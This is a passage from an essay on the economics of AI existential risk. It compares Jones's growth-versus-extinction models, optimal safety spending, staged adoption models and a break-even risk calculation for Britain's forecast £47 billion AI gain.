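Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. American agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year for somebody with 40 years to live. Consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. A yearly risk of 1% is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, and growth of 10% is worth having. At a risk of 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, and society should switch the AI off at once. Jones calls both risk rates "completely made up", but the comparison shows that a difference no forecaster could reliably detect can reverse the decision.

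Government forecasts predict much smaller gains. Under the same rule, Britain's original forecast of 1.5 percentage points a year would justify a yearly extinction risk of up to 0.25%, and the OBR's central forecast of 0.2 points would justify up to about 0.03%.

As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them and extra consumption becomes worth less. With a yearly risk of 1%, society should therefore stop once the value of a year of life has risen from six years of consumption to ten. How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

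With a γ of 1, society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a 33% chance of extinction over that time. With a γ of 2, it stops after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and accepted a 4% chance. With a γ of 3, it stops after about two and a half years, having accepted a 2% chance. In later slides, Jones (2025) explained the caution at higher values by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television and that people need more years to enjoy what they have. He also wondered whether entrepreneurs might be less averse to risk.

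Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compared a wider set of scenarios and likewise found the results "extremely sensitive" to risk aversion. They point out a weakness in such models, which use one number to describe both how people feel about gambles and how they feel about consuming now or later. Someone could easily be cautious about gambles but relaxed about when they consume.

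Economists disagree about the right value of γ. The Treasury's discount rate uses a γ of 1, because its 2% allowance for rising incomes is expected income growth of 2% multiplied by γ. British officials who used that value in Jones's model would accept the one-in-three gamble. The Treasury did not choose this value with extinction in mind, and values that work well for roads and hospitals may be a poor guide to a choice this large.

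### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's second model, the risk occurs only once, when society adopts the AI, and he calculates the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people have a 1% chance of dying each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate either stays the same or halves.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
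|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Infinite consumption adds little in the lower two rows because satisfaction has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. On the scale Jones uses for a γ of 2, life in America today scores 6 and the ceiling is 7. Ordinary growth would gradually deliver most of that last point without AI, so AI only brings it forward.

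The benefit of living longer has no such ceiling. Suppose people discount the future by 1% a year and face a 1% yearly chance of death. The rest of their life is then worth 50 years at today's level of satisfaction (1 ÷ 2%). If the death rate halves, it is worth about 67 years (1 ÷ 1.5%). Giving up a certain 50 years for a chance of 67 is worthwhile if the chance of losing everything is below 25%. This effect accounts for most of the jump to 26.5% and 29% in the table. Jones says in the slides that each person dies either from cancer or from AI, and only the total risk matters.

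The longevity result is the best argument in these models for taking large risks, but it makes the bold assumption that AI would halve the death rate, giving a life expectancy of 200 years. Jones argues that an AI able to produce 10% growth would surely also produce medical advances. That is plausible, but he has no evidence for an improvement of that size. By the same arithmetic, cutting the death rate by a tenth would justify a risk of only about 5%. The growth forecasts that governments cited in 2025 include no comparable fall in death rates.

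The model also offers only two choices, adopting AI now or never. Jones acknowledges that it might be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, an online post written for effective altruists, adds the option of a pause. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, its author found that some pauses were worthwhile.

### How much to spend on safety

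If AI is coming anyway, the practical decision is how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those it threatened. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than average output per person. Jones's formula for the best amount is

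*safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life*

For a cautious first estimate, he assumes that spending 1% more reduces the risk by a hundredth of 1% of its size, that the risk is 1%, and that an average American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three (0.01 × 0.01 × 180) gives 1.8%.

The full model gives a much higher figure. In the main case, the risk is 1% within ten years, money could remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Americans spend a slightly larger share on health care. In other cases, the best level of annual spending ranges from 5.9% of output, when money can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, when people also care about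 one future generation as large as the present one.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. None of these simulations included future generations. When the risk could be as high as 10% instead of 2%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of simulations in which the best amount was zero fell to 13%.

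The zeros show how much the results depend on how well safety spending works. In the main case, the first dollar spent brings three dollars of benefit, so if spending were one-fifth as effective, even the first dollar would bring less than a dollar of benefit. The same happens if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of research reduces extinction risk, and Jones chose the effectiveness values without data. The model also treats society as one decision-maker, but a country that pays for safety research can't be sure that developers elsewhere will use it.

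Even so, current spending is far below these amounts. One per cent of British output is about £30 billion a year, roughly 450 times the budget of the AI Security Institute. Today's level would be justified only if the calculation were wrong by a very large factor. If the risk is tiny or money can't reduce it, the calculation supports spending nothing.

### How fast to adopt a risky technology

Most government plans concerned adoption, so a model of adoption is closer to the decision ministers faced. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) describe an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some of the industries that adopted it can't switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable it has become. The harms they have in mind include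 disinformation, mass unemployment, cyberattacks and worse outcomes.

Waiting has value because each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated chance of a future one. In their example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%, and if one does happen, it comes after 20 years on average. The estimated chance of a future disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do least damage, then in the others as confidence grows. Every industry has adopted it after about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and after almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

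Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Faster improvement makes an irreversible disaster more damaging. It also moves more of the technology's total benefit into the distant future, so delaying adoption by a few years loses a smaller share of it. If the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

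The decades in this example depend on the model's assumptions and are not a forecast. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters gain almost nothing. Under the formula, no industry should therefore adopt it for roughly the first 18 years in the slower case or 9 in the faster one. AI tools that already save people time would justify an earlier start. The model also assumes that the technology improves, and that society learns about its dangers at the same speed, whether or not anyone uses it. If people discover dangers mainly by using AI, early trials in a few industries are more useful. Acemoglu and Lensman accept this, and add that faster adoption could become the best policy if regulation prevented misuse.

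Their finding about private companies depends less on the exact numbers. A company that bears only part of the damage from a disaster will adopt AI too early. It may also adopt AI in the wrong places, since a social media platform could profit from spreading disinformation even if that was disastrous for democracy. A tax can correct the timing, but a uniform tax can't change the order in which industries adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider keeping AI out of the most dangerous uses until the evidence is better, while leaving other industries free to adopt it. They see the risk categories of the EU's AI Act as a version of this approach.

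In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) find that taxes also fall short because developers disagree about the risks and regulators can't observe each developer's beliefs. They recommend that the regulator first decide whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a controlled trial and, after a trial, use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

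Other researchers favour faster growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argued in a 2024 paper that humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not rich enough to spend much on safety. If a dangerous stage carries a risk of 0.1% a year, getting through it in 25 years instead of 50 cuts the total risk from about 5% to 2.5%. Growth also makes people richer and so more willing to give up consumption for safety. Their argument works when the danger comes from staying at a certain level of technology, as in a world that keeps nuclear weapons. It is weaker when the danger comes from moving to a new technology, because faster growth doesn't remove that step and may leave less time to prepare for it.

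The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make extinction risk from AI a serious subject, argued for limited haste in 2026. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone alive today will eventually die. Counting only people who already exist, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting. Under many assumptions, he favors developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully. Like Jones's result on longevity, his conclusion depends on AI greatly extending lives.

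### A break-even risk for the £47 billion

A similar calculation is possible for Britain's £47 billion a year. It is illustrative arithmetic, with rounded inputs, and no official body has endorsed it. The Department for Transport told a parliamentary committee that it values preventing a death on the roads at £1.75 million in 2010 prices. British prices have risen by roughly half since then, which makes it about £2.6 million now. The calculation uses £2.5 million and a population of 69 million:

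*£2.5 million × 69 million people = £172.5 trillion*

*£47 billion ÷ £172.5 trillion = 0.027%, or about 1 in 3,700*

If AI adds more than 0.027 percentage points to the yearly chance that everyone in Britain dies, the expected loss is larger than the £47 billion gain. The total loss assumed here is higher than the £138 trillion in the previous section because that example used £2 million per death.

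The result depends on how the gain is defined. The second and third rows of the table use the average gain over ten years, calculated as before for a £3 trillion economy. The last row assumes that government policy causes a tenth of the £47 billion.

| Gain | Value per year | Break-even added risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| The government's figure as stated | £47 billion | 0.027% (1 in 3,700) |
| Growth 1.5 points faster, accumulated | £259 billion | 0.15% (1 in 670) |
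| Growth 0.2 points faster, accumulated | £33 billion | 0.019% (1 in 5,200) |
| A policy that causes a tenth of the £47 billion | £4.7 billion | 0.0027% (1 in 37,000) |

For comparison, the 2022 tournament's median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% from forecasters and 3% from AI specialists, or about 0.005% and 0.04% a year if spread evenly. A gain of £47 billion is more than five times the expected loss at the forecasters' rate, but less than the expected loss of about £66 billion a year at the specialists' rate. Both forecasts cover AI worldwide, so they should be compared with the whole gain from AI in the first three rows. The last row needs an estimate of how much British policy alone changes the risk, which nobody has made.

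Several features of the calculation make the break-even risk look too high. The £47 billion was the most the government thought possible, so a realistic gain would justify a smaller risk. The calculation also leaves out future generations. Jones's modest allowance for them triples the value of what people stand to lose, which would lower the break-even risk to 0.009%, or 1 in 11,000. Using the American value of about $10 million per life would have nearly the same effect. Human extinction would also kill about 120 times as many people as live in Britain. If all their lives counted equally, the break-even risk would be about 1 in 440,000.

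However, the £47 billion leaves out gains after the first decade and any lives AI saves. If AI prevented 1,000 deaths a year in Britain, that would be worth another £2.5 billion, using the same values.

### Can extinction have a price?

The official value of preventing a death applies only to small risks to individuals. HM Treasury warns that the figure "is not the value of a life" and does not intend it for emergencies. Critics conclude that multiplying it by a whole population is meaningless. Most people would pay something to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, but no sum would persuade them to accept certain death.

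That objection rules out £172.5 trillion as a price for extinction, but it is weaker against the break-even risk. An added risk of 0.027% a year is roughly ten times a British resident's yearly chance of dying on the roads, which is still a fairly small risk for each person and of the kind the official value covers. The main difference is that everybody would die together. Jones's models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equally bad as 10% of people dying for certain, because each person faces the same odds. He notes that many people disagree, since only extinction ends every family, culture and future generation, and that their view would justify more caution.

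People who refuse to put a monetary value on extinction still have to decide how much to spend on preventing it, and in practice their refusal often leaves the loss out of the comparison. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments don't need a special theory about the distant future to take such risks seriously, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis that counts only people alive today already justifies large spending. Jones reaches the same conclusion in his paper on safety spending.

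A gamble that is fair for an average person can be bad for many others. In Jones's model, poor people have more to gain from growth, so they should accept more risk than rich people with the same preferences. The models add everyone's gains and losses together, so they don't show whether a few companies or one government should be allowed to take the gamble on behalf of people who would refuse it.

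### Probabilities, delay and discounting

Unreliable probabilities are a serious problem for any recommendation that depends on them. The simulations on safety spending, for example, treat every risk between 0% and 2% as equally likely, with no evidence for that choice. The break-even method avoids this, but people still have to judge whether the risk is above or below 1 in 3,700. Uncertainty doesn't favour either side by itself. Acemoglu and Lensman show that when the damage is uncertain, any chance of large, irreversible damage lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damage is small.

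Supporters of faster development reply that delay also causes deaths. If AI halved Britain's death rate of about 1% a year, each year of delay would mean around 345,000 more deaths. If each life counts equally, a year's delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by at least half a percentage point to be worthwhile for people now alive. Counting years of life instead would favour delay more, because most of the 345,000 would be old, while extinction would also kill children. The argument for speed is strongest for medical uses of AI and gives little reason to hurry systems that don't save lives.

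A lower discount rate can reduce or increase the extinction risk people would accept. If AI brings only wealth, giving more weight to the future reduces it, because people have more to lose. With infinite consumption and a γ of 2, cutting Jones's discount rate from 1% to slightly below zero lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. Readers who think no gain could justify a 91% chance of extinction have good reason to doubt the assumptions behind that result.

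British officials already discount effects on life and health at 1.5% a year instead of the usual 3.5%, because, as HM Treasury explains, an additional year of life doesn't lose value as people get richer. Jones's results on longevity rest on the same reasoning. At these rates, a death 30 years from now counts about 80% more than a loss of income in the same year, if the two would count equally today. An appraisal that used 3.5% for everything would understate both the danger of a later catastrophe and the value of the lives that medical AI might save.

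### Whether the largest gains bring the largest risks

Comparing £47 billion with extinction may be a mismatch, because much of the gain that governments forecast could come from software that drafts letters, writes code or answers customers, and hardly anybody expects today's office tools to end humanity. Jones thinks an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be an existential threat. If so, the risk is small when growth is modest and larger when growth reaches 10%. A report that quotes the highest growth estimates while assuming the risks of a chatbot combines the benefits of one scenario with the lower risk of another.

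AI's economic benefits and risks do not always rise together. A narrow system for designing proteins might produce large medical gains with little risk of losing control, although it could help somebody make a weapon. A model with strong hacking skills could be dangerous long before it added much to national output. But the companies that sell office tools also use the revenue to develop more powerful systems, and subsidies for computing power can support both. Economists would need separate estimates for each kind of AI to tell which policies produce useful software and which mainly speed up the systems that worry them. None of the models here includes such estimates. Acemoglu and Lensman come closest, because the industries in their model differ in how much damage a disaster would do, and they would let the safer ones adopt AI first.
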